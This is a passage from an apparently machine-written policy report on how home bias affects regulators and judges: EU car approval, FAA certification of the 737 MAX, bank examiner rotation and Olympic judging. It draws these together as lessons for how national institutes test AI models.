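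The American system gave the EPA less reason to be lenient. A manufacturer can't take its car to a more lenient federal agency. Manufacturers test their own cars and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats about 15 percent of the tests, some chosen at random and some by risk.

### The reform of 2018

The EU replaced its type-approval law with *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), adopted on 30 May 2018 and in force since September 2020. The reform still let manufacturers choose which authority approved their cars and kept the EU-wide certificate, but it added checks by people who had not issued the approval.

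Each country must now check cars already on the market, one for every 40,000 newly registered and at least five a year. At least a fifth of these checks must include an emissions test. The auditors calculated that this could mean 11 cars a year for the Netherlands, three of them tested for emissions. The office that runs the checks must be strictly separate from the one that grants approvals.

When testers take products from the open market, the manufacturer cannot prepare the sample. Testers can do the same with AI, but only with open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones.

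The Commission gained its own powers to test cars, order recalls, suspend or withdraw approvals, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Its Joint Research Centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's average between 2009 and 2013. However, the Commission can fine a manufacturer only if no member state has already done so. On its face, this rule would allow a government to protect a local company from a large European fine by imposing a small national one.

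The Commission must also assess the approval authorities themselves every five years. Teams from two other countries' authorities may examine how an authority supervises its technical services, though no peer review is needed if a national accreditation body supervises them. Peer reviewers know where to look for problems, which a general auditor may not. But their authorities compete for the same manufacturers' fees, and a reviewer from a country with its own carmaker may be lenient in the hope of the same treatment when its own authority is reviewed.

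Independent organisations with an interest in safety or the environment may also run tests, although portable emissions equipment alone can cost about €80,000. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament welcomed the market checks and greater transparency, but regretted that the Parliament had not created independent European oversight.

### What changed

New diesel cars became much cleaner, mostly because of a better test. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. By November 2018, 463 diesel types from 28 brands had passed with NOx at or below 168 milligrams per kilometre. Two earlier generations had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because manufacturers can also tune cars to the conditions of the road test. But they could not have passed it by switching off emission controls outside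 the laboratory.

The governments had made even this test more lenient than it needed to be. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams, and the Commission had proposed 128 for the road. According to the Parliament's inquiry, 11 countries, including Italy, France, Spain and Britain, strongly opposed the stricter proposal, and some took a different position in public than in the committee. The separate checks on the authorities would not have exposed this, because the rule itself was lenient.

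The evidence for the new oversight is weaker. The European Court of Auditors (2024) examined how Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had checked the carbon dioxide figures that manufacturers declared for new cars. In 2020 and 2021 German officials attended 79 of the manufacturers' tests, Italian officials attended two, and officials from the Netherlands, which has no large carmaker of its own, attended none. The pandemic accounts for some of the absences, and the Commission had excused them. But only Germany could show that manufacturers had run the minimum number of tests. Germany, which had the most car companies to protect, was therefore the most diligent of the three. None of the 81 tests revealed a problem, which could be because the figures were honest or because the manufacturers conducted the tests themselves.

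Checks on cars already in use fell short in all three countries. Germany was still building its own laboratory. Italy found no contractor and tested no cars in either year. Test cars needed a suitable mileage and a proper service history, and they were hard to find when the pandemic drove up demand for used cars. The Commission had tested 50 vehicles by the end of 2021, about as many as it had planned to test in one year. By mid-2023 it had not assessed any approval authorities and had no plans to, though the five-year deadline for doing so was September 2025.

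Courts have set clearer limits on the national authorities. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that reduced exhaust cleaning outside a range of 15 to 33 degrees Celsius. Volkswagen had included it in the update meant to replace its cheating software, and the KBA had approved the update. The court held that the new software was also a defeat device. Engine protection could not justify such a device if it would operate for most of the year in normal driving. The KBA had let a German manufacturer rely on engine protection while reporting Fiat's timer to Brussels. The timer is harder to defend, because an engine does not need more protection after 22 minutes, but the court rejected Volkswagen's justification as well.

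In November 2022, in a case Deutsche Umwelthilfe brought against the KBA's approval of a Volkswagen update, the court held that environmental associations must be able to challenge approvals before national courts. Both rulings rested on the 2007 emissions rules, so they did not result from the 2018 reform. They let outsiders who don't depend on fees or have a manufacturer to protect contest a home authority's decision.

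## The Boeing 737 MAX: home certification and foreign re-examination

An aircraft maker's designs must be certified by its own country's authority, whereas a European carmaker can choose which national authority approves its designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft. Other countries then validate the certificate, normally after a much shorter review of their own. Agreements between governments set out how far each side may rely on the other, and the one between the United States and the European Union has been in force since 2011. As with cars, a mistake by the certifying authority affects every country that relies on its approval.

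On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of a design from 1967. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board, and regulators abroad began to check Boeing's work themselves.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, the company's own employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the agency's rules.

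After the crashes, the FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the European Union, to review the MAX's flight controls alongside its own staff and NASA's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme.

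The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans. It delegated more as the work went on, including the safety documents on the new flight-control software, which it had first kept for itself. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use to get expertise they would otherwise lack. But Boeing's procedures made it hard for the delegates to watch for problems on the FAA's behalf. Delegates had to try to resolve any difficulty inside the company first, and had to report any technical conversation with the FAA to Boeing's unit.

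### How Boeing classified the hazard

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add software called MCAS, which was meant to keep the aircraft handling like earlier 737s. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one.

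Boeing first designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let the software move the tail further, but it did not update its safety analysis because it considered the high-speed case the critical one.

Regulators sort failures by how bad the outcome could be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "hazardous", one grade below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure may occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. To meet the easier target, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions:

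P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The system itself could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours. The joint reviewers thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. The figure also looks misplaced because a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, as happened in both crashes.

The classification also depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would react to a runaway tail control within four seconds, and that repeated activations were no worse than one because the crew would correct each in turn. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and found the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees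 acting for the FAA knew about this. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of these employees did.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play the software down. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and those discounts could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. In 2016, hours after its managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the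 approval and the request.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this, so the next crew did not know. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated four times, killing 157 people.

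### Pressure on both sides

In Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The joint reviewers also found signs of such pressure. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. Unhappy employees may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the House committee also found that FAA managers had once overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, on lightning protection for the 787.

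The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. After the first one, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway tail control, told Boeing to redesign the software, and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs. In February 2019 the FAA office that supervised Boeing drafted a review that found no breach of the rules.

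Some of this was ignorance rather than partiality. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. However, the FAA's ignorance resulted from letting employees of Boeing, a national champion, check the company's own work. This meant Boeing's interests could shape the result even if nobody at the FAA wanted to favour the company.

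The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, was as critical of the FAA as the House report, which Democratic staff wrote under a Republican president, so the criticism was probably not just partisan. The committee's investigators alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was re-examining the redesigned aircraft.

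### Who grounded the MAX, and when

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Allowed it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 |
| Britain | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
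| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

On 11 March, the day China grounded the aircraft, the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to justify any action. On the evening of 12 March it said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the agency that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the Ethiopian wreck was in a position that could allow MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m., a few hours after Canada.

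The authorities that grounded the MAX before the FAA did probably had no better data. They treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as enough reason to stop flights until someone showed that it was safe, whereas the FAA wanted evidence that it was dangerous. Home bias would explain the difference, but so would reluctance to admit its own mistake, since the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA had also acted against Boeing before, grounding the 787 in 2013 after battery failures that killed nobody. No country grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. Foreign regulators had no American company to defend, but they were still relying on the FAA's account of the problem.

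### Safety or leverage in Beijing

China was in a trade war with the United States in March 2019, and Boeing was one of America's largest exporters. A Chinese state company, COMAC, was also developing a competitor to the 737. China was the first country to ground the MAX, which embarrassed the FAA and put pressure on Washington, so some people suspected that Beijing was using safety as a bargaining tool.

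China's grounding of the MAX can be explained without politics. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off. Within two days most other major authorities had also grounded the plane, including those of Australia, Britain and Singapore, which had no comparable quarrel with Washington. The decision was expensive for China, whose airlines had nearly a hundred MAXs, more than the 74 that American airlines were flying. Beijing had also passed up an earlier pretext, the Lion Air crash in October 2018, when the trade war was already under way.

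The return to service is more ambiguous. China set much the same conditions as the European regulator: the design changes had to be certified, pilots had to be retrained and investigators had to establish the causes of the crashes. China lifted its ban more than a year after the United States and over ten months after the EU, but in the same month as Indonesia and three months after Singapore.

Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023 or take delivery of new ones until January 2024. Pandemic restrictions cut Chinese air travel severely in 2022, so airlines needed few additional aircraft that year. Traffic recovered in 2023, however, so low demand does not explain why deliveries remained halted. In April 2025, during another round of tariff increases, Chinese airlines stopped accepting Boeing aircraft, reportedly on government orders. They resumed after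 the two countries agreed to a truce. The Chinese government was evidently willing to use Boeing's sales as leverage, but it did not need its safety regulator to do so that time. Most likely, China grounded the MAX for safety and politics prolonged its absence.

### The joint review, the new law and Europe's own tests

The joint review gave regulators from China and Indonesia access to Boeing's certification records. Its 28 members did not have to agree on recommendations, so the FAA's representatives could not block one by refusing to agree. But the FAA set the review's terms, which excluded the decision on returning the MAX to service. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators. Despite its foreign members, the review was no harsher than the American inquiries,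 so it is difficult to dismiss as an attack by competitors.

According to the review, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had recommended during the original certification that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document. This is awkward for the Europeans, because EASA had asked for something close to the right evidence and the MAX was still approved without it.

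Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and makes company supervisors who interfere with their work liable to fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. These provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS, but the act leaves delegation in place, and Boeing still pays the employees who act for the FAA.

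EASA came to trust the FAA less, and in April 2019 told it that EASA would approve the design changes itself and review other critical systems of the MAX. EASA flew its own tests in September 2020 and cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA did. FAA (2021) had already identified reliance on one sensor and repeated activation as the first two safety issues, and EASA accepted the same main remedies. It went further by letting European crews disconnect a false stall warning and by getting Boeing to agree to develop an additional source of data on the angle of the nose.

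The second examination therefore mostly confirmed the first, but it was still useful because the FAA knew throughout that a capable foreign regulator would go through the same evidence. Few other regulators could have done this. EASA had experienced test pilots and engineers, and its market was so large that Boeing had to cooperate. EASA was independent of American interests, but it had an interest of its own as the home regulator of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. It still accepts most American certification work.

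### What ICAO audits can detect

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors use a standard list of questions about a country's laws, staffing, training, licensing, aircraft certification and accident investigation. ICAO then publishes a score for how much of the required oversight the country has in place. It can also issue a public warning about a serious deficiency.

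Such audits can show that a country has too few inspectors or no legal power to stop an unsafe airline. Auditors ask rich and poor countries the same questions, which makes it hard for one government to single out a rival. But they examine the aviation authority, not the aircraft. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its process on the MAX, so an auditor who checked whether the process existed and officials used it could have been satisfied. Auditors might have noticed that 45 people were supervising 1,500, but they would have been very unlikely to find a wrong assumption about pilots in Boeing's internal papers.

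Countries check most closely where they expect weak safety oversight, and few had expected it from the FAA, Boeing's home regulator. The EU banned Lion Air from its airspace between 2007 and 2016 because of concerns about safety in Indonesia, while it accepted aircraft that the FAA had certified.

### Whether oversight improved

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, February 2021) quoted the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains". The inspector general also doubted that the FAA's new oversight methods could spot future high-risk problems in Boeing's certification unit.

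On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory to reach faulty rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It said the FAA's ineffective enforcement and auditing contributed to the accident, because the agency had failed to make Boeing correct repeated defects.

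This shows that the FAA was still missing problems at Boeing five years after the crashes, though not that the reforms to design certification had failed, because the fault was in manufacturing. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits. An expert panel required by the 2020 act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its certification staff more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and layoffs.

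The FAA reacted differently this time, grounding 171 aircraft within a day, limiting Boeing's production and putting more inspectors in the factories. It may have learned from 2019, though a hole in the side of an aircraft also leaves less room for doubt than two crashes still under investigation. The FAA has also been slower to approve new versions. At the end of 2025 it had still not certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10, both years behind schedule.

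In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it gave part of that authority back, with Boeing's staff and the FAA's own inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks. The agency could directly measure how lenient the company's employees are by comparing the defects found in its own weeks with those found in Boeing's.

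## Measured bias: bank examiners and winter sports judges

American bank examiners have taken turns since the 1990s, much as the FAA's and Boeing's inspectors now do, and economists have used this to measure how lenient one side is. Figure skating and ski jumping allow a similar measurement, because judges from several countries mark the same performance.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

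Bank examiners in the United States rate each bank from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one in extreme difficulty. The rating is called CAMELS, after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and lead regulators to refuse it permission for a merger.

Average ratings alone don't show which regulators are lenient, because American banks have some choice of regulator. A lenient one may attract weak banks, give them the poor ratings they deserve, and so look strict. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a new regulator after its previous ones began examining its property appraisals and one type of mortgage more closely.

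The Riegle Act of 1994 removed this difficulty for many state-chartered banks. To cut red tape, it let state and federal examiners alternate, every 12 months for most larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares about 45,000 ratings that state and federal examiners gave to 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, a bank is no more likely to be in trouble when federal examiners arrive than when state examiners do. If one group consistently gives the same banks worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners or from how banks behave towards them.

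Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, which is about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. Most examinations leave the rating unchanged, so the gap is clearer in the examinations that change it.

| Rating changes, 1996–2010 | Number | By federal examiners (%) | By state examiners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 5,946 | 62 | 38 |
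| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 2,730 | 69 | 31 |
| Downgrades at banks that the Federal Reserve shares with a state | 655 | 73 | 27 |
| Downgrades at banks that the deposit insurer (FDIC) shares with a state | 5,291 | 60 | 40 |
| All upgrades | 2,951 | 45 | 55 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners. The ratio in their counts is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones. State examiners also made most of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that leaves most to the examiner's judgement.

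The real gap between state and federal ratings may be larger. Banks knew which regulator would examine them next, and some began to adjust the profits and bad loans they reported in the two quarters before a federal exam. If the adjustments made these banks look healthier, federal examiners gave them lower ratings than state examiners did despite seeing better figures.

### Whether the lenient examiners were wrong

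The rotation shows that the examiners differed but not which side was right, since strict examiners might have been punishing sound banks. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the banks afterwards.

In states whose examiners were the most lenient compared with federal examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid their bailout money from the financial crisis. The FDIC also had to sell troubled banks' assets there at larger discounts. An individual bank was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later if the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger.

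The bank-by-bank result is partly circular, because a problem bank is defined as one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, and the stricter side may have given the rating. Failures and discounts depend less on an examiner's opinion. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that leniency caused the losses. In their 2013 abstract, they wrote that inconsistency "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but in the final version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote that it "may" do so.

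Strictness doesn't seem to have hurt borrowers much. When federal examiners took their turn, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but their lending grew as fast as before, at least in the short run.

The study also compares rotation with the system it replaced, in which state and federal examiners both took part in every examination of a bank. Agarwal and colleagues followed banks for two years before and two years after their first rotation, alongside similar banks whose supervision had not changed. After rotation began, ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the comparison group, and banks reported fewer bad loans. The likely reason is that the stricter examiner now took part in only every other examination. Rotation let researchers measure the leniency, but it also allowed more of it than simultaneous examination had.

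### Why state examiners were softer

Concern for the local economy was the strongest explanation for the gap between state and federal examiners' ratings. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap widened by about half. A comparable fall in house price growth widened it by about a fifth. State examiners were therefore softest when banks were most likely to be in trouble. Even without bribes or friendships with bankers, an official has reason to hesitate when a harsh rating may close a local bank in a recession. An AI tester whose country has one struggling developer would be in a similar position.

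States were also closer to the federal standard if they spent more of their budget on training or had more examiners with over five years' experience. Budget size relative to assets supervised made no difference, and neither did the number of examiners per bank. If AI testing works the same way, a larger appropriation for CAISI would reduce leniency only if the agency spent it on training or experienced staff.

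Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. Convictions of public officials and rankings of state integrity laws did not predict how lenient a state's examiners were. The prospect of a job in finance did not seem to make examiners more lenient either, because states whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were stricter. But the researchers also treat these moves as a sign of ability, so the same result could appear if examiners were hoping for jobs but were also more able.

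State examiners were also more lenient towards large banks, by about 30 percent for each standard deviation in size. States charge banks for supervision in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. That looks like the problem with fees in European car approval, but large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily move elsewhere, which could also explain the leniency. In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) concluded that industry influence over regulators explained some of the differences between states. The later version's finding of no support for corruption does not show that fees are harmless.

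Banks, like carmakers, may go where officials are easier on them. More new banks opened in the states with more lenient examiners, although those states may have attracted banks for other reasons.

### Europe's joint teams

National supervisors in the euro area were in the same position as American state examiners, but did not alternate with a federal examiner. In July 2011 Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the EU's stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession, but it needed a rescue by October. Such failures damaged national supervisors' reputation because they had seemed unwilling to act in time against their own countries' banks.

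The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the assets of the largest banks in 2014 and took over their supervision that November. A joint team of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors now examines each bank. The ECB official who leads the team does not normally come from the bank's home country. National staff know the bank and its market, and the ECB has less reason to protect the bank.

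Agarwal and colleagues wrote before the teams began work, when the European plan seemed likely to resemble the American system of shared supervision. They warned that national supervisors would favour their own banks most in hard times, especially banks too large for the local economy to lose. They recommended fixed triggers that would let the more distant supervisor step in without a request from the national supervisor.

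Their evidence on the years before the Riegle Act is some reason to prefer a joint team to taking turns, since the strict side is present at every examination. But this reasoning assumes that the strict side prevailed when the two disagreed. That is less certain in a joint team, where national staff may do much of the work and decide what their foreign colleagues notice. The joint report on Kimi K3 has the same weakness, because readers can't tell whether either institute wanted a harsher text.

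### Measuring home bias on the ice

Until 2002, skating judges gave each performance up to 6 points for technical merit and up to 6 for artistic impression. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz 2006) studied two seasons before 2002 and found that judges scored skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, or roughly 0.16 points out of 12.

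A bias of that size is easy to detect. If one compatriot judge marks each performance, the average difference over n performances has a standard error of about 1/√n standard deviations. After 20 performances the standard error is 0.22, so a bias of 0.45 is two standard errors from zero.

However, comparing judges on the same panel misses whatever the other judges do in response. Skating judges seem to have traded votes, each marking up the other's compatriots. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption*, captures the whole advantage by comparing the same skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel:

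s = b·j + a + n + e.

Here s is the score for a performance, a is the skater's usual quality, n is how generously judges marked in that round, and e is whatever else affected the score. The variable j is 1 if a judge from the skater's country sat on the panel and 0 if not, so b is the benefit of having one. Skaters may perform better near home, where judges from their country are also more common, so Zitzewitz also controlled for the location of the competition. This reduced the estimated benefit by only about 10 percent.

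In the seasons before 2002, only 25 to 30 percent of this benefit came from the compatriot judge's own mark. The rest came from the other judges, who also marked the skater higher when her compatriot was on the panel.

Suppose that on a panel of nine, the compatriot judge adds 0.3 points and each of the other eight adds 0.1. The panel's average rises by about 0.12 points. Someone who compared only the judges within the panel would see that the compatriot scored 0.2 points above the rest and conclude that she raised the average by about 0.02 points. That estimate would miss more than four-fifths of the advantage.

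Zitzewitz tested every way of dividing the ten countries with the most skaters into two blocs. The best fit put France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in one bloc and Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in the other, with China and Japan in neither. These blocs resembled the alliances alleged in the scandal at the 2002 Olympics, even though he left the disputed competition out of the data.

Ski jumping judges also favoured their compatriots, but the other judges on the panel compensated in their own marks. Panels with equally partisan members could therefore produce quite different results, depending on whether the other judges corrected for the bias or exploited it.

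### Who chooses the judges

The difference between the two sports may come from who appoints the judges. In ski jumping, the international federation chose Olympic judges who had shown the least bias, while in skating, national federations chose the most biased.

In Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), Zitzewitz explains that ski jumping judges showed less favouritism in minor competitions, apparently to keep their chance of an Olympic place. Skating judges showed more in minor competitions, and he suggests pressure from their federations may have made them more biased than they wanted to be. A national federation has little to lose by sending a partisan judge to a panel, and may win a medal.

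The comparison covers only two sports, and other differences between them could also matter. Ski jumping judges mark a flight lasting a few seconds, whereas skating judges must also assess artistic quality. Central selection does not remove the bias either. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found that ski jumping judges still favoured compatriots between the 2010/11 and 2016/17 seasons, and that the bias was stronger among judges from more corrupt countries.

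AI testing has no counterpart to the ski federation, because each government appoints the head of its own institute. An international network could choose which institutes tested a given model, but its members would have to accept that they might not be chosen.

The way a panel combines its marks can also encourage deals. Before 2002, skating placed competitors by their median rank, so five of the nine judges could decide a result on their own. This protected against one or two rogue judges but helped anyone who could assemble five. Ski jumping discards extreme marks, and Zitzewitz thinks both sports went too far in ignoring outliers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, he warned that excluding extremes "looks good" but may have a real downside. If a group of AI institutes reported only their median result, the report would omit an alarming result that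 only one of them found.

### When skating hid the judges' names

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair that most observers thought was better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement. The Canadians were also awarded gold.

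From the 2002–3 season, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. It reasoned that a judge who had promised a vote could break the promise without being caught, which would make deals worthless. The objection was that the public could no longer catch a biased judge either. The union promised to watch for bias itself.

Zitzewitz could still estimate the total benefit of a compatriot judge, because his method requires only knowing who sat on the panel. He compared 2,976 performances before the reform with 3,678 after it, under the same scoring system, and found that the benefit rose by about 20 percent. That increase could be due to chance, but the reform was supposed to reduce the benefit. Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which alone should have reduced it by about 6 percent.

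Skating then brought in a points system that gives each jump or spin a fixed value for difficulty. Judges mark how well the skater performs each one and score the programme as a whole. The benefit of having a compatriot on the panel again rose slightly by most measures. There was no benefit in the fixed values or the deductions for falls, which suggests that the benefit elsewhere did not come from skaters performing better in front of a compatriot. Bias appeared only where judges used discretion, and it was mostly larger for the more subjective scores, as with the bank examiners' view of management.

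Vote trading also seems to have survived under the points system. A skater gained 0.39 points from having a compatriot on her own panel, and 0.09 points from having one judge a different event at the same competition, even though that judge could not mark her.

The effect of the change is hard to isolate, because the union enlarged the panels and began to drop some marks at random at the same time, and the scandal itself may have made judges more careful. Zitzewitz had no similar sport without a reform for comparison. His method shows that a skater does better with a compatriot on the panel but not which score is fair, since the compatriot could be offsetting a prejudice that the other judges share.

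Even so, there is little evidence that secrecy reduced favouritism. Zitzewitz thinks this was because only the union could monitor the judges. When marks are public, anyone can look for bias and check other people's claims about it, but an organisation that monitors its own judges may prefer to find nothing. He recommended restoring the names and publishing all the marks in a single dataset. The dataset would help outsiders but give nothing new to judges who had made a deal, since they could find out how a colleague voted by reading a score sheet. The union went back to named marks before the 2016–17 season.

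An AI institute that withholds its results but assures the public that it tests everyone equally is asking for the same trust as the skating union did. The closest equivalent of Zitzewitz's proposal would be to publish scores for each model and each test in a form that others can analyse. The skating union's reason for secrecy may also apply to individual AI testers, since an official can more easily punish an employee whose identity is known. But an institute can publish its scores in full without naming the staff who ran each test.

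### Many judgements of a known standard

Economists could measure these biases because they had thousands of judgements. The gap between federal and state bank examiners was 0.095, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in ratings. If a bank's rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.31, the figure in the bank study, the difference between one federal and one state rating has a standard deviation of about 0.44. It would then take about 86 such pairs for a gap of 0.095 to be two standard errors from zero. The American and British institutes have published separate cyber results on two of the same Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so only a very large difference between the two testers could be detected.

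Bank examiners and skating judges also apply standards that are known in advance and change little from year to year. AI tests change as models become too capable for them, and CAISI dropped a whole field between two reports two months apart. When two testers disagree, the cause may therefore be a difference in their tests rather than bias. Bank failures later provide a check on examiners that AI testing mostly lacks, because a model wrongly passed as safe may cause no visible harm for years.

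The banks in the study also could not turn examiners away, so a similar comparison of AI testers would work best with open-weight models, which institutes can test without the developer's permission. Several institutes could agree to run the same fixed tests on every major open-weight release, including American ones, and publish their scores separately. After a few dozen releases, outsiders could estimate whether each institute favoured its own country's models, much as Zitzewitz estimated judges' bias towards skaters from their own countries.

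## Judging a rival: the missile gap and Britain's Huawei testing centre

Officials who assess a rival country's technology often see very little of it, unlike bank examiners or skating judges. Their superiors may also hope for a particular answer. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Half a century later, Britain and the Chinese company Huawei agreed to set up a centre to examine Huawei's equipment, under rules meant to make the findings hard to dismiss.

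### How bombers became missiles

The "missile gap" grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of essays and declassified documents, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence reasoned that about twice as many must exist, that the factory would speed up production, and that a second factory would follow. In 1956 the United States officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

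At the time the armed services analysed Soviet forces, and the Air Force covered bombers. A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor got involved through their study of Soviet weapons spending. In photographs of Bison bombers they saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, which would halve the estimate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But if the batches had been of ten, each sighting would have had an even chance of showing one of the missing numbers, and ten sightings in a row without one would happen about once in a thousand times.

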